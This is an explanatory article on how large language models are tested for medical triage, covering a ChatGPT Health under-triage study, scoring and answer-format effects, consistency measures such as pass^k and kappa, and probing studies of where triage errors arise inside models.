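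How a tester scores such cases can greatly change the result. If only the emergency department had counted as correct for those 24 vignettes, the under-triage rate for all possible and certain emergencies together would have been about 70%. If the asthma patient had also received the double label, 28 of the 33 errors behind the published 52% would have disappeared, leaving 5 errors in 32 responses, or 16%.

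The same choice affects comparisons of newer models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 matched the reference label exactly in 77.3% of 150 responses, and its score rose to 88.7% when answers the researchers had listed in advance as acceptable also counted. Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 70.7% to 82.0%. Comparing one model's lenient score with the other's strict score would badly misstate the gap between them.

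### What ChatGPT Health got right and wrong

On the vignettes with one correct disposition, ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the scale.

| Correct disposition | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| Doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
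| Emergency department now | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

Press accounts differ on whether 35% and 48% are success or failure rates. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) presents them as error rates. Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* reports that ChatGPT correctly identified non-urgent cases only 35% of the time. Pulse is right, because Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement lists both figures as accuracy. The confusion is understandable, since the abstract gives the two numbers straight after a phrase about dangerous failures.

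Pulse also wrongly reported that ChatGPT had under-triaged more than half of the cases, a figure that applies only to the emergencies. Of the 480 responses in the table, 43 (9%) were not urgent enough.

Most of the errors were also off by only one step on the scale. All 33 responses that under-triaged an emergency recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and ChatGPT Health never recommended the emergency department for someone who should have stayed at home. That one step matters a great deal for the asthma patient. The response described his raised carbon dioxide as an early warning, then cited his ability to speak in full sentences as reassurance.

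### What 33 out of 64 responses can show

A confidence interval gives a range of rates that would be compatible with the result. If the 64 emergency responses were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.516 × 0.484 / 64) = 0.062,

or 6.2 percentage points. The 95% interval would extend 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 39% to 64%.

This calculation is naive because the 64 responses come from only four vignettes, which describe only two patients. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma patient in 15 of 16 variants without measurements and 13 of 16 with them. It under-triaged the patient with ketoacidosis in 0 of 16 variants without measurements and 5 of 16 with them. One reviewer in the *Peer Review File* pointed out that using variations that barely affect the answers is not the same as testing the model 960 times.

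A rough correction is to treat each vignette as one observation. The four under-triage rates are then 94%, 81%, 0% and 31%. Their mean is still 51.6%, but their standard deviation is 43.7 points, so the standard error is 43.7/√4, or 21.9 points. With four observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18 instead of 1.96. The interval is therefore 51.6% plus or minus about 70 points, which includes every possible rate. The 64 responses are about as informative as five independent ones, and even five is an overestimate because two vignettes about the same patient resemble each other.

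Repeating the same four vignettes would probably give a rate fairly close to 52%, but that rate may not hold for other emergencies, such as heart attacks or sepsis. If the true rate across emergencies were near 50%, a tester would need about 96 different emergencies to estimate it to within 10 percentage points.

The under-triage rate also depends on which emergencies are tested. When a reviewer questioned the small number, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery). ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses to these cases. Counting them equally with the original responses lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Neither figure is an estimate of how often the product misses real emergencies, because the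 team did not sample the cases from emergencies that users have. The team also ran the added cases on 27 January, possibly on a newer version of the model.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the model recognises classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is developing. This fits the results, but it is based mainly on one case, a man with asthma, and deserves a proper test.

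### Comments from friends, and suicide alerts

The comments from other people included false reassurance, such as a friend saying the problem was nothing serious. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that the comments shifted triage recommendations with an odds ratio of 11.7. This odds ratio applies only to borderline cases, where the recommendation differed from the model's baseline answer four times as often with a comment (32 of 240 responses, 13.3%) as without one (8 of 240, 3.3%).

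The odds ratio is much larger than four partly because the statistical model used to estimate it compares variants of the same vignette. An odds ratio calculated directly from the totals would be about 4.5. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 36.6.

The abstract attributes the effect to family or friends who minimised the symptoms, but some of the comments raised false alarms. Of the 40 changes, including 8 without any comment, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent. The odds ratio therefore measures how easily a comment of either kind changed a borderline recommendation, and reassurance alone could have had a larger or smaller effect. In clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or an emergency department, under-triage was slightly less common with a comment (13.4%) than without one (17.9%), but the difference could easily be due to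 chance.

In other models, a comment can change the answer even in a clear emergency. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case, it chose the emergency department in all 8 variants without a comment but in only 1 of the 8 with one. GPT-5.2 chose it in all 16 variants.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also checked when ChatGPT Health displayed a banner linking to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, a US helpline. They used seven patients with suicidal thoughts, each described with and without medical findings, and tested 16 variants of each description. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. For one man who had a specific method in mind, it appeared all 16 times when the case had no test results and never in the 16 variants that included normal blood tests, although normal results do not make him any safer.

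The senior author, Girish Nadkarni, says in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the alerts were inverted relative to clinical risk. The supplement's counts support this only weakly. By its classification, the alert banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients with active suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, and in 23 of 96 to patients with active thoughts and no method. All 23 came from a single scenario. For the patient with passive thoughts, normally the lowest risk of the three, the banner appeared in only 2 of 32 responses. In their reply to the reviewers, the researchers wrote that they had found no systematic relationship between the banner and severity. There is much stronger evidence that the alerts were unpredictable, which is itself a serious fault in a safeguard.

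### OpenAI's reply and the newer product

An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the research but told Medical Economics that it did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The company designed the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The spokesperson added that access was limited and that OpenAI was still improving safety before a broader release. Healthcare Brew (2026) also quotes the company as saying that the service "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". That disclaimer does not resolve the study's concern, because a user can ask how urgent a symptom is without asking for a diagnosis.

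OpenAI released ChatGPT Health more broadly in July, replacing the GPT-5-mini-based version that Ramaswamy and colleagues had tested. TechTarget's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT Health to all adult U.S. users* reports that free users now get GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users get GPT-5.6 Sol. Because about 70% of health conversations had taken place outside the dedicated health space, OpenAI now also lets users draw on their connected health information in ordinary chats. A test of the health space alone would miss most of the advice people receive.

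According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health Feature for All US Adults*, OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognising symptoms that may need urgent attention and at asking relevant questions. Researchers could check part of this claim by rerunning the 60 vignettes, which are public, though newer models may have been trained on them.

OpenAI's point about conversations is fair, because the test prompt required the model to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters even if it would normally ask a question first. The model also had to state its confidence, but this did not predict whether its answer was right once the researchers compared responses to the same vignette.

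### Answering by letter or in prose

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried to find out how much these instructions matter. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work, so they tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google directly.

Their first study used 17 new cases, which language models had written under a physician's direction. Five models answered under exam-style instructions and then replied freely to messages written as a patient might write them. Accuracy was 63.6% under the exam-style instructions and 70.1% in the free replies. The team then used a case of an asthma attack that required emergency care and changed only the form of the answer, asking each model 25 times in each form.

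| Model | Chose the emergency department by letter | Recommended it in prose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 (16%) | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 (24%) | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 (0%) | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

A tester who had used only letter answers would have concluded that three of these models could not recognise a dangerous asthma attack. But this was a single case, different from Ramaswamy's, and a model that fails one asthma case when answering by letter can pass another. When the team used Ramaswamy's original symptoms-only asthma vignette with its exact instructions, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in all 16 variants, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7.

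The second study used all 60 original vignettes, one variant of each, and six models. A language model rewrote the vignettes as patients' messages, which were meant to keep the same facts. A physician on the team checked every rewrite, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency. The six models answered both the original vignettes and the rewritten messages, sometimes by choosing a letter and sometimes in prose.

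| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the full original instructions | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Prose, with those instructions removed | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's message | Prose | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's message | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

With the original wording, removing the instructions hardly affected overall accuracy but doubled the under-triage of emergencies. Reporting only accuracy would have hidden the change that matters most to patients.

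The percentages in the last column come from the same four vignettes as the 52%, so they are no better as estimates for emergencies in general. With the original prompt, all eight errors were on the asthma patient without measurements. The comparison between formats is more useful because every format was tested on the same cases.

The 17% also can't be compared directly with the 52%, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran one variant of each vignette and Ramaswamy and colleagues ran 16. On the variants Fraile Navarro and colleagues used, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergencies, or 25%.

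### Turning prose into a disposition

A program can read an answer given as a single letter, but a judge has to decide which disposition a paragraph of advice recommends. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, as judges and told them to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if things changed. The two judges disagreed on 11.5% of the prose answers to patients' messages.

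The two judges disagreed far more on some emergencies. Six models answered the original symptoms-only ketoacidosis case in prose. One judge counted one of the six answers as sending the patient to the emergency department, and the other counted five. Across all four emergencies in that format, the under-triage rate for the same answers was 46% according to one judge and 25% according to the other.

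Some of these answers were scored too low because the scale has no level for same-day care. In the ketoacidosis case that gave only symptoms, the models typically told the patient that this looked like ketoacidosis, that he should check his glucose and ketones and be seen that day, and that he should go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he could not check them. In the asthma case without measurements, they advised care within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department. Every prose answer to a patient's message that a judge scored too low on these emergencies was scored as "doctor within 24–48 hours", which is slower than what the models had advised.

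The physician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe, which suggests that part of the 50% comes from the scoring. The sample was small and deliberately full of difficult cases, so it does not show that the models are safe in general.

The size of that part is unknown because the models wrote a new answer for each format. Asking for a letter may have changed the advice as well as the score, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues say their design cannot separate the two. Conditional advice also depends on the reader remembering the conditions. Bean and colleagues found that people often lost part of what a model had told them, and a patient who remembers only "be seen today" might wait for an afternoon appointment.

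A tester can at least avoid forcing every answer onto the scale. The respiratory study put responses with no explicit recommendation in a separate category, which held between two and six of each model's 150 answers. A category for conditional advice would be even more useful. In Fraile Navarro's second study, by a keyword count, 60% of the prose answers to patients' messages made more urgent care depend on something the model did not yet know, and 37% asked the patient a question.

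A single-message test treats the model's answer as final, although in real use the patient could reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose scripting the patient's replies, so that models can ask questions and all get the same facts. They consider this the most important experiment missing from the research, including their own.

### Why the second study reversed the first

In the first study, scores were 6.4 points higher with patient-style messages and prose answers than with the exam format, but in the second they were 3.1 points lower. Fraile Navarro and colleagues have withdrawn the general claim, made in an earlier version of their paper, that natural interaction improves triage.

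One reason they give is that the first study changed several things at once. Its patient-style condition also dropped the general instructions that developers place before a user's message, and one set of its messages left out measurements. The second study kept all the facts and varied the wording and the answer format separately. Neither patients' wording nor prose answers lowered overall accuracy much alone, but accuracy fell when the two were combined.

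They give scoring as the main explanation for the reversal, because judges have to fit prose answers to a four-point scale, while letter answers need no interpretation. The same was true in the first study, however, so scoring cannot explain the reversal unless the cases also differed.

The first study's ketoacidosis patient had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting and breathing rapidly. Every model sent this patient to the emergency department in every format, so the judges had little to interpret in the prose answers. The second study's patient was alert and could keep down sips of water, so the models gave conditional advice. Prose answers probably score better than lettered ones when a model clearly favours the emergency department but picks the wrong letter, and worse when its advice falls between two levels of the scale. This would fit related work on smaller models, which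 suggests that the format affects the stage where a model produces its answer rather than the stage where it reads the case.

Chance may also have played a part. The first study had only 17 scenarios, and the main statistical tests in both studies treated different models' answers to the same case as independent, which makes a difference look more certain than it is. For the asthma case, however, the jump from 0–24% to 100% is far too large to be chance.

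### What a test report has to state

Researchers should first report how many different emergencies they tested and how they chose them. They should count variants and repeated runs separately from the emergencies. They should also give results for each case along with the total, so that readers can see whether one patient dominates the rate, and treat the cases as the sample when calculating the confidence interval.

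The report should also name who labelled the cases, publish their individual votes, and give the score with and without borderline answers. At least one labeller should come from outside the team that wrote the cases. The report should present under-triage and over-triage together, because the referral threshold affects both.

Researchers should report the full prompt with their results. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend running the same cases with lettered answers and with free-prose answers, reporting symptoms-only cases separately from those with measurements, and letting the model ask questions before scoring its disposition. If judges convert prose answers into dispositions, researchers should report how often the judges disagreed, particularly on emergencies, and include a sample checked by clinicians. They should also give the date, the model version and whether they tested a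 consumer product or only the model behind it.

In a January 2026 test, ChatGPT Health had to answer each case with one of four letters and could not ask questions. It recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours in 28 of 32 responses about a patient with asthma and 5 of 32 about a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis. The research team's physicians would have sent both patients to the emergency department. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses about four textbook emergencies.

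## Measuring whether a model is consistent

ChatGPT Health sent the asthma patient to the emergency department in only 3 of the 16 variants of his case that included measurements. Ramaswamy and colleagues submitted each variant once, so it is unclear whether the details they varied, such as his race or a friend's comment, changed the answer, or whether the answers would have varied just as much on identical text.

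A consistent model changes its triage disposition when, and only when, something clinically relevant changes. Testers use "consistent" for five separate properties, and a model can have some without the others.

| Property | What the tester changes | What should happen | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Nothing | Same disposition | Share of cases with the same answer, or the right one, on every run |
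| Stability to irrelevant changes | Wording, tone, name or sex | Same disposition | Flip rate: share of pairs in which the disposition changes |
| Response to red flags | One dangerous finding is added | More urgent disposition | Share of pairs that become more urgent |
| One standard across formats and settings | Form of the answer, or type of service | Same referral threshold | Difference in missed emergencies and needless referrals, or in the implied cost ratio |
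| Agreement between risk and advice | Whether the model gives a probability or a recommendation | Advice fits the model's own estimate | Share of recommendations on the wrong side of the threshold |

### Right on average and right every time

Suppose two models are each 90% accurate at choosing between two dispositions. Model A has an independent 90% chance of being right each time it runs on any case. Model B is always right on 90% of cases and always wrong on the rest. The chance that model A is right on all five runs of a case is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

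| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Right on all five runs | 59% | 90% |
| Right on at least one of five runs | over 99.9% | 90% |
| Same answer on all five runs | 59% | 100% |
| Majority of five answers is right | 99% | 90% |

A service could reduce Model A's errors by running it five times per patient and using the most common answer, which would be right 99% of the time. It could instead refer every patient for whom at least one of the five runs returns "emergency". That would miss about one emergency in 100,000, but it would also send 41% of patients without an emergency to hospital, so the choice again depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral.

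Running model B again only makes its errors look more certain. Correcting them requires different training, better instructions or a fixed rule for the cases it gets wrong. The errors are easier to study, though, because a tester can reproduce them.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over patient records, distinguishes inconsistent answers from consistently wrong ones. It reports the share of cases a model gets right on all k runs, written pass^k, and the share on which all k runs agree. The second share minus the first is the share of cases the model gets wrong in the same way every time, which is 10% for model B and almost none for model A.

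Testers often have more runs of a case (n) than they want to score together (k). If the model is right on c of the n runs, the chance that k runs picked at random from the n are all right is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of software agents on long healthcare tasks, averages this chance over its tasks. With k = 5, a case with nine right answers out of ten scores 126/252, or 50%, because half of all possible sets of five include the wrong answer.

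Real models usually fall between A and B, giving the same answer every time to some cases and varying on others. That variation can be useful. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) used disagreement among five runs to pick out diagnoses that a clinician should review. This worked much better than relying on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, but it took five full consultations per case and cannot catch an error that the model repeats all five times.

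### The worst of several answers

Pass^k works for answers that are either right or wrong. When answers are scored on a scale, testers can use worst-at-k, which is the lowest score among k answers to a case, averaged over all cases. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) collected ten answers to each of 60 cases and calculated worst-at-k from k of the ten, drawn at random. As k rises from 1 to 10, worst-at-k falls faster for an erratic model. If the only possible scores are 0 and 1, worst-at-k is the same as pass^k.

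OpenAI's HealthBench, which grades answers to health conversations against physicians' criteria, includes a worst-case test. Its early results, now out of date, include average scores of 0.60 for o3 and 0.32 for GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that scores dropped by a third in the worst case. If that held for o3, its worst answers would have averaged about 0.40.

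A low worst-case score on such a test is hard to interpret for triage, because the worst answer may have left out an explanation but still sent the patient to the right place. A triage tester therefore needs to count separately the emergencies that a model under-triages at least once in k runs.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Raw agreement flatters a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer. If a model said "emergency" at random 90% of the time without considering the patient at all, two runs would still agree on 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²). Kappa corrects for this:

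kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The random model gets a kappa of 0. If its two runs instead agreed on 95% of cases, its kappa would be (0.95 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.72. Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to three or more runs. A weighted kappa counts a disagreement between "emergency" and "stay home" as worse than one between neighbouring levels. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) used a weighted kappa for this reason when it ran an AI agent five times on each of 100 readings from patients' home monitors.

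A model that always answers "emergency" is perfectly consistent. All its runs agree, rewording never changes its answer, and it never misses an emergency. Correcting for chance agreement doesn't help, because the model's kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) calculated that this rule would score 50% accuracy on 50 urology cases, half of them emergencies, and would send the other 25 patients to hospital needlessly. Consistency is only useful in a model that is also accurate, so studies need to report the two together.

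### How repeatable current models are

On 15 August 2026, Cai and colleagues submitted each of those 50 cases to six commercial models three times, in Chinese and in a new conversation each time. Two urologists sorted the answers into three categories: immediate emergency department visit, routine outpatient visit and home observation.

| Model | Same level on all three runs | Fleiss' kappa | Emergencies under-triaged at least once |
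|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Afu | 96% | 0.96 | 0 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 0.94 | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen 3.8-MAX | 92% | 0.92 | 0 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 90% | 0.89 | 0 of 25 |
| Kimi 3.0 | 84% | 0.83 | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 0.76 | 3 of 25 |

Claude under-triaged emergencies in 5 of its 75 responses (7%), but these errors affected 3 of the 25 patients (12%). Claude was inconsistent on at least two of those three patients, giving the right advice in some runs and under-triaging them in others.

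Claude's answers varied on 11 of the 50 cases, and at most three of those 11 were emergencies. It never sent a non-emergency to the emergency department, so on the other eight or more it must have switched between an outpatient visit and home observation. An agreement rate over all cases combines these less dangerous switches with ones that could kill a patient.

Despite the zeros in the table, a model that under-triaged none of 25 emergencies could still under-triage up to about 11% of similar ones at least once in three runs, at 95% confidence. The cases also stated the facts fairly completely and came from a single specialty, so the results may not apply to cases with missing facts or to other specialties.

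The respiratory study described earlier, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, asked each of its 150 questions twice. Physicians judged that both answers would lead the patient to do the same thing in 94.0% of pairs for ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% for Grok 4.1. Major triage changes, such as from emergency care to home care, occurred in 2, 5 and 8 of the 150 pairs, respectively. The two rounds were several days apart and used consumer websites, where a company can update a model without telling users, so some of the changes may reflect model updates rather than random variation.

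These percentages are not comparable with those from the urology study, because the rate of full agreement depends on how many answers are compared. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its answers will all match in 82% of pairs, 73% of sets of three and 59% of sets of five. Agreement is also a poor measure of safety. ChatGPT-5.5 was the most consistent of the three models on respiratory questions, yet in the first round it under-triaged 4 of the 50 high-risk ones.

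### Details that should not matter

A flip rate means little without a baseline for how often the model changes its answer when the input stays the same. Young and Matthews (2026) provide this baseline in *EQUITRIAGE*. They took written summaries of more than 9,000 real emergency visits in Boston, made a copy of each with the patient's gender and first name swapped, and asked five models for an ESI level.

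The triage level changed in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1 Nano and 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super, with the other three models in between. For Gemini 3 Flash, it changed in 11.7% of pairs but only 0.4% of the time when the same text was repeated, so almost all of the changes came from the swap. That 0.4% baseline can't be assumed for the other models. If Nemotron-3-Super often changes its answer on identical text, part of its 43.8% is noise.

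The flip rate also does not show the direction of the changes. Nemotron flipped most often, but it gave the less urgent level to the female and male versions almost equally often, which makes triage more random for everyone. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the less urgent level to the female version 2.15 times as often as to the male version, which puts women at a disadvantage.

Removing the name, age and gender from the text cut Gemini's flip rate to 0.5%, which was almost certain to happen because the two versions are nearly identical without those details. It is more useful to know that Gemini's agreement with the levels assigned by hospital staff fell by only 2.3% in relative terms. But age often matters clinically, and a service that hides it may become less accurate for particular groups of patients without much effect on the average.

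Asking the models to reason step by step increased the flip rate in four of the five models and reduced agreement with staff in all five. Yamin and colleagues, however, had found that reasoning helped several models follow a stated cost ratio. A developer therefore cannot assume that more reasoning improves every kind of consistency.

A patient's tone can affect a model's triage decisions more than their gender does. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote cases to swap or remove the patient's gender, to sound more emotional or colloquial, or to sound more uncertain. Five older models and ten physicians decided whether each patient could manage at home, whether they needed to be seen in person, and whether they needed a test or referral. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original cases (91.7% against 90.5%). When the patient's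 language became more colourful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 16.

Rewriting a case can accidentally change its medical content, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while the models' accuracy fell by 1.3 to 14.2 points. Selecting cases this way partly explains why the physicians' accuracy held steady, but the drop in the models' accuracy is still informative because the rewrites had not changed the physicians' majority decision.

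A fall in accuracy also understates how often answers flip, because changes from wrong to right cancel out changes from right to wrong. The most consistent model in this analysis, MedGemma-27B, was the least accurate on the original cases.

### Findings that should matter

A test of whether a model responds to red flags starts with a mild case, such as the 24-year-old's sore throat, and adds one dangerous fact, such as that he can no longer swallow his saliva. The score is the share of these pairs, each made up of the original and altered case, in which the disposition becomes urgent enough. Adding a harmless sentence of similar length to another copy of the mild case would show whether the model responds to the danger or just to extra text. The always-emergency model fails this test because it sends the patient to hospital even in the mild case.

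Adding information to a case can also change a model's triage in the wrong direction. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient with ketoacidosis only when the case included measurements, although these supported the diagnosis and should have made a referral more likely.

*Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026) studies a related problem in clinical agents that follow a patient over time. The models were much better at recognising relevant evidence than at updating their picture of the patient or choosing the next action. Models that ranked high at recognising evidence also tended to rank high at using it (a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 means identical rankings), but the correlation fell to 0.53 for describing the patient's state and 0.37 for choosing the next action. Testing only whether models notice red flags may therefore lead to choosing the wrong one for triage.

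Patients also leave red flags out. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) gives the example of a model that does not ask for more information when a 41-year-old woman reports only a headache that began the day before. It argues that standard benchmarks rarely score whether a model looks for missing facts. A tester could run the same case twice, once with the red flag in the first message and once with it in a scripted reply that appears only if the model asks the right question. Comparing the results would show whether the model fails because it doesn't ask about the red flag or because it doesn't act on it.

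### One standard, and advice that fits the estimate

*Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026) tested medical models that interpret images as well as text, and found that reversing the order of multiple-choice answers changed performance by up to 20 points. Extra medical training did not fix this and sometimes made the models more fragile. For triage, consistency can be measured by how much the rates of missed emergencies and needless referrals each change between formats.

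The right disposition for the same message can differ between settings, but the cost ratio should stay the same unless someone has chosen to change it. Evaluators could recover a model's implied ratio in each setting with the method Yamin and colleagues used.

Asking a model about risk and action separately also tests whether its advice fits its own risk estimate. If a service refers patients at a 9% risk of an emergency, and the model estimates a 30% risk but advises the patient to stay home, the model may be applying a higher threshold than the service's, or no stable threshold at all. To distinguish the two, the tester finds the threshold that best fits the model's recommendations and counts the recommendations that still contradict it. Adjusting the threshold can correct one that is too high, but it can't correct these remaining inconsistencies.

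*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in cancer care. Depending on the model, between 3.1% and 9.1% of answers mentioned the correct next step in their reasoning but ended with a different decision. Some of these answers may be less contradictory than they seem, because reasoning that lists several options can mention the right one without favouring it. A lower rate also did not mean better decisions, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest because it readily committed to some action, often a wrong one.

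### Where the format effect arises inside a model

Researchers can examine models whose internal workings are public to find where such mismatches begin. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each one. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from those numbers, such as whether a case is an emergency. If the probe succeeds, the numbers contain that information, though the model may not use it.

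Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, used probes on three small open models, with the 60 cases from the ChatGPT Health study rewritten as patients' messages. The probe had to predict whether the emergency department was an accepted disposition, first from the patient's message and then from the last token before the model began its answer. The ranges below include both answers given as a letter and answers given in prose.

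| Model | Probe AUROC, patient's message | Probe AUROC, just before the answer | Accuracy in prose compared with letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95–0.96 | 0.87–0.88 | 16.7 points higher |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 | 0.80–0.84 | 10.0 points lower |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.49–0.53 | 6.7 points lower |

The urgency signal was strong in the message but weaker just before the answer, and in Qwen it had disappeared by then. Features that respond to medical content were also inactive there, while features tied to the multiple-choice instructions dominated. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the format effect probably arises when a model selects its answer, after it has processed the case.

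Part of this evidence is weaker than it appears, because the models process text from left to right and the instructions came after the patient's message. The message therefore had to produce nearly the same numbers in both formats, as the team acknowledges. The loss of signal before the answer also occurred in both formats, so it cannot alone explain why their results differed. One possible reason is that a model writing prose can draw on the patient's message again as it writes, while a model choosing a letter answers immediately.

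The direction of the effect also depended on the model. The smallest model often chose "within weeks" when the right answer was "within 24–48 hours". Its accuracy rose from 55.0% to 69.8% when the team shuffled which letter stood for which disposition, close to the 71.7% it achieved in prose. The other two models hardly changed. The original assignment of letters therefore caused much of the smallest model's apparent failure, and a tester could have found this without looking inside the model. When the researchers altered the internal features linked to the format, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed, so they have not shown that those features cause the effect.

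### The 53-point gap

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether information inside a model could be used to correct its advice. The test used 400 cases, 144 of which physicians had judged to contain a hazard. A probe on the open model Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, but the model's written answers flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%). The paper describes this difference as a 53-point gap between the model's internal knowledge and its output.

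The gap is probably real but smaller than 53 points. Subtracting the two figures is questionable because AUROC measures only ranking, while the 45.1% also depends on how readily the model raises an alarm. A high alarm threshold could produce such a gap by itself, but it probably doesn't fully explain this one, since Qwen also flagged 40 of the 256 harmless cases.

The measured detection rate also depended on how the team scored the answers. A program searched them for keywords and missed advice phrased as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better program raised the measured rate to 72.9%. Also, 21 of the hazards concerned privacy, for which emergency language would be odd.

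The mix of cases may have helped the probe. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patients. A classifier that detected only whether a physician had written the case would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. Testing the probe separately on physician-written cases and on real messages would show how much of its success came from recognizing medical content, although only 12 of the real messages were hazards.

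Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of changing a model's internal numbers while it was answering. The first method set the values of medical concepts built into a different model, Steerling-8B. The second amplified features of Qwen that were more active on hazards. The last two, activation patching and a "truthfulness" vector, both pushed Qwen's numbers from their average on missed hazards towards their average on detected ones.

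| Intervention, at its best setting | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Medical concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Hazard features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Truthfulness vector | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing random concepts in Steerling-8B corrected 26 missed hazards but made the model miss 29 it had previously detected, so choosing the medical concepts gave no clear advantage. Activation patching and the truthfulness vector produced no net gain at standard strength. At high strength, the vector did best, but it still left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. The team ran out of computing time before comparing that setting with a random vector of the same strength.

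These failures do not show that the gap is permanent. Basu and colleagues suggest two other approaches, which they did not test. One is to use a probe as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person, which would not require the model to change its answer. The other is to train the model to detect hazards, including by reinforcement learning, because training changes how the model produces its answers instead of disturbing that process partway through.

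## Checking behaviour in emergency departments, conversations and clinical software

Real patients may leave out facts that a vignette would include, and nobody may ever learn the right disposition. A vignette score is therefore only a rough guide to how a model will perform on hospital records, in live conversations or in clinical software.

### Why a vignette score does not carry over

Some errors come from facts that never reach the model. Lee and colleagues gave models the transcripts of 1,057 triage conversations from three Korean hospitals. In 62 of them, the three best models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) agreed with each other but not with the nurse, and a review found the nurse at fault in only four. The models rated 36 of these patients as less urgent than the nurse had. A clinic or another hospital had referred 12 of the 36, but nobody mentioned the referral in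 the conversation. Other patients in this group played down their symptoms. The models rated the other 26 as more urgent than the nurse had, and 13 of those had minor injuries with some mention of pain or bleeding.

Patients may also give a misleading reason for their visit. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 114 patients at a Boston clinic started a chat with AMIE, a Google chatbot that takes medical histories. Two turned out to want help with something other than the complaint in the clinic's records. One concern was related to pregnancy and the other to mental health, and the study excluded both kinds. Vignettes based on the recorded complaints would have tested the wrong problem for these two patients.

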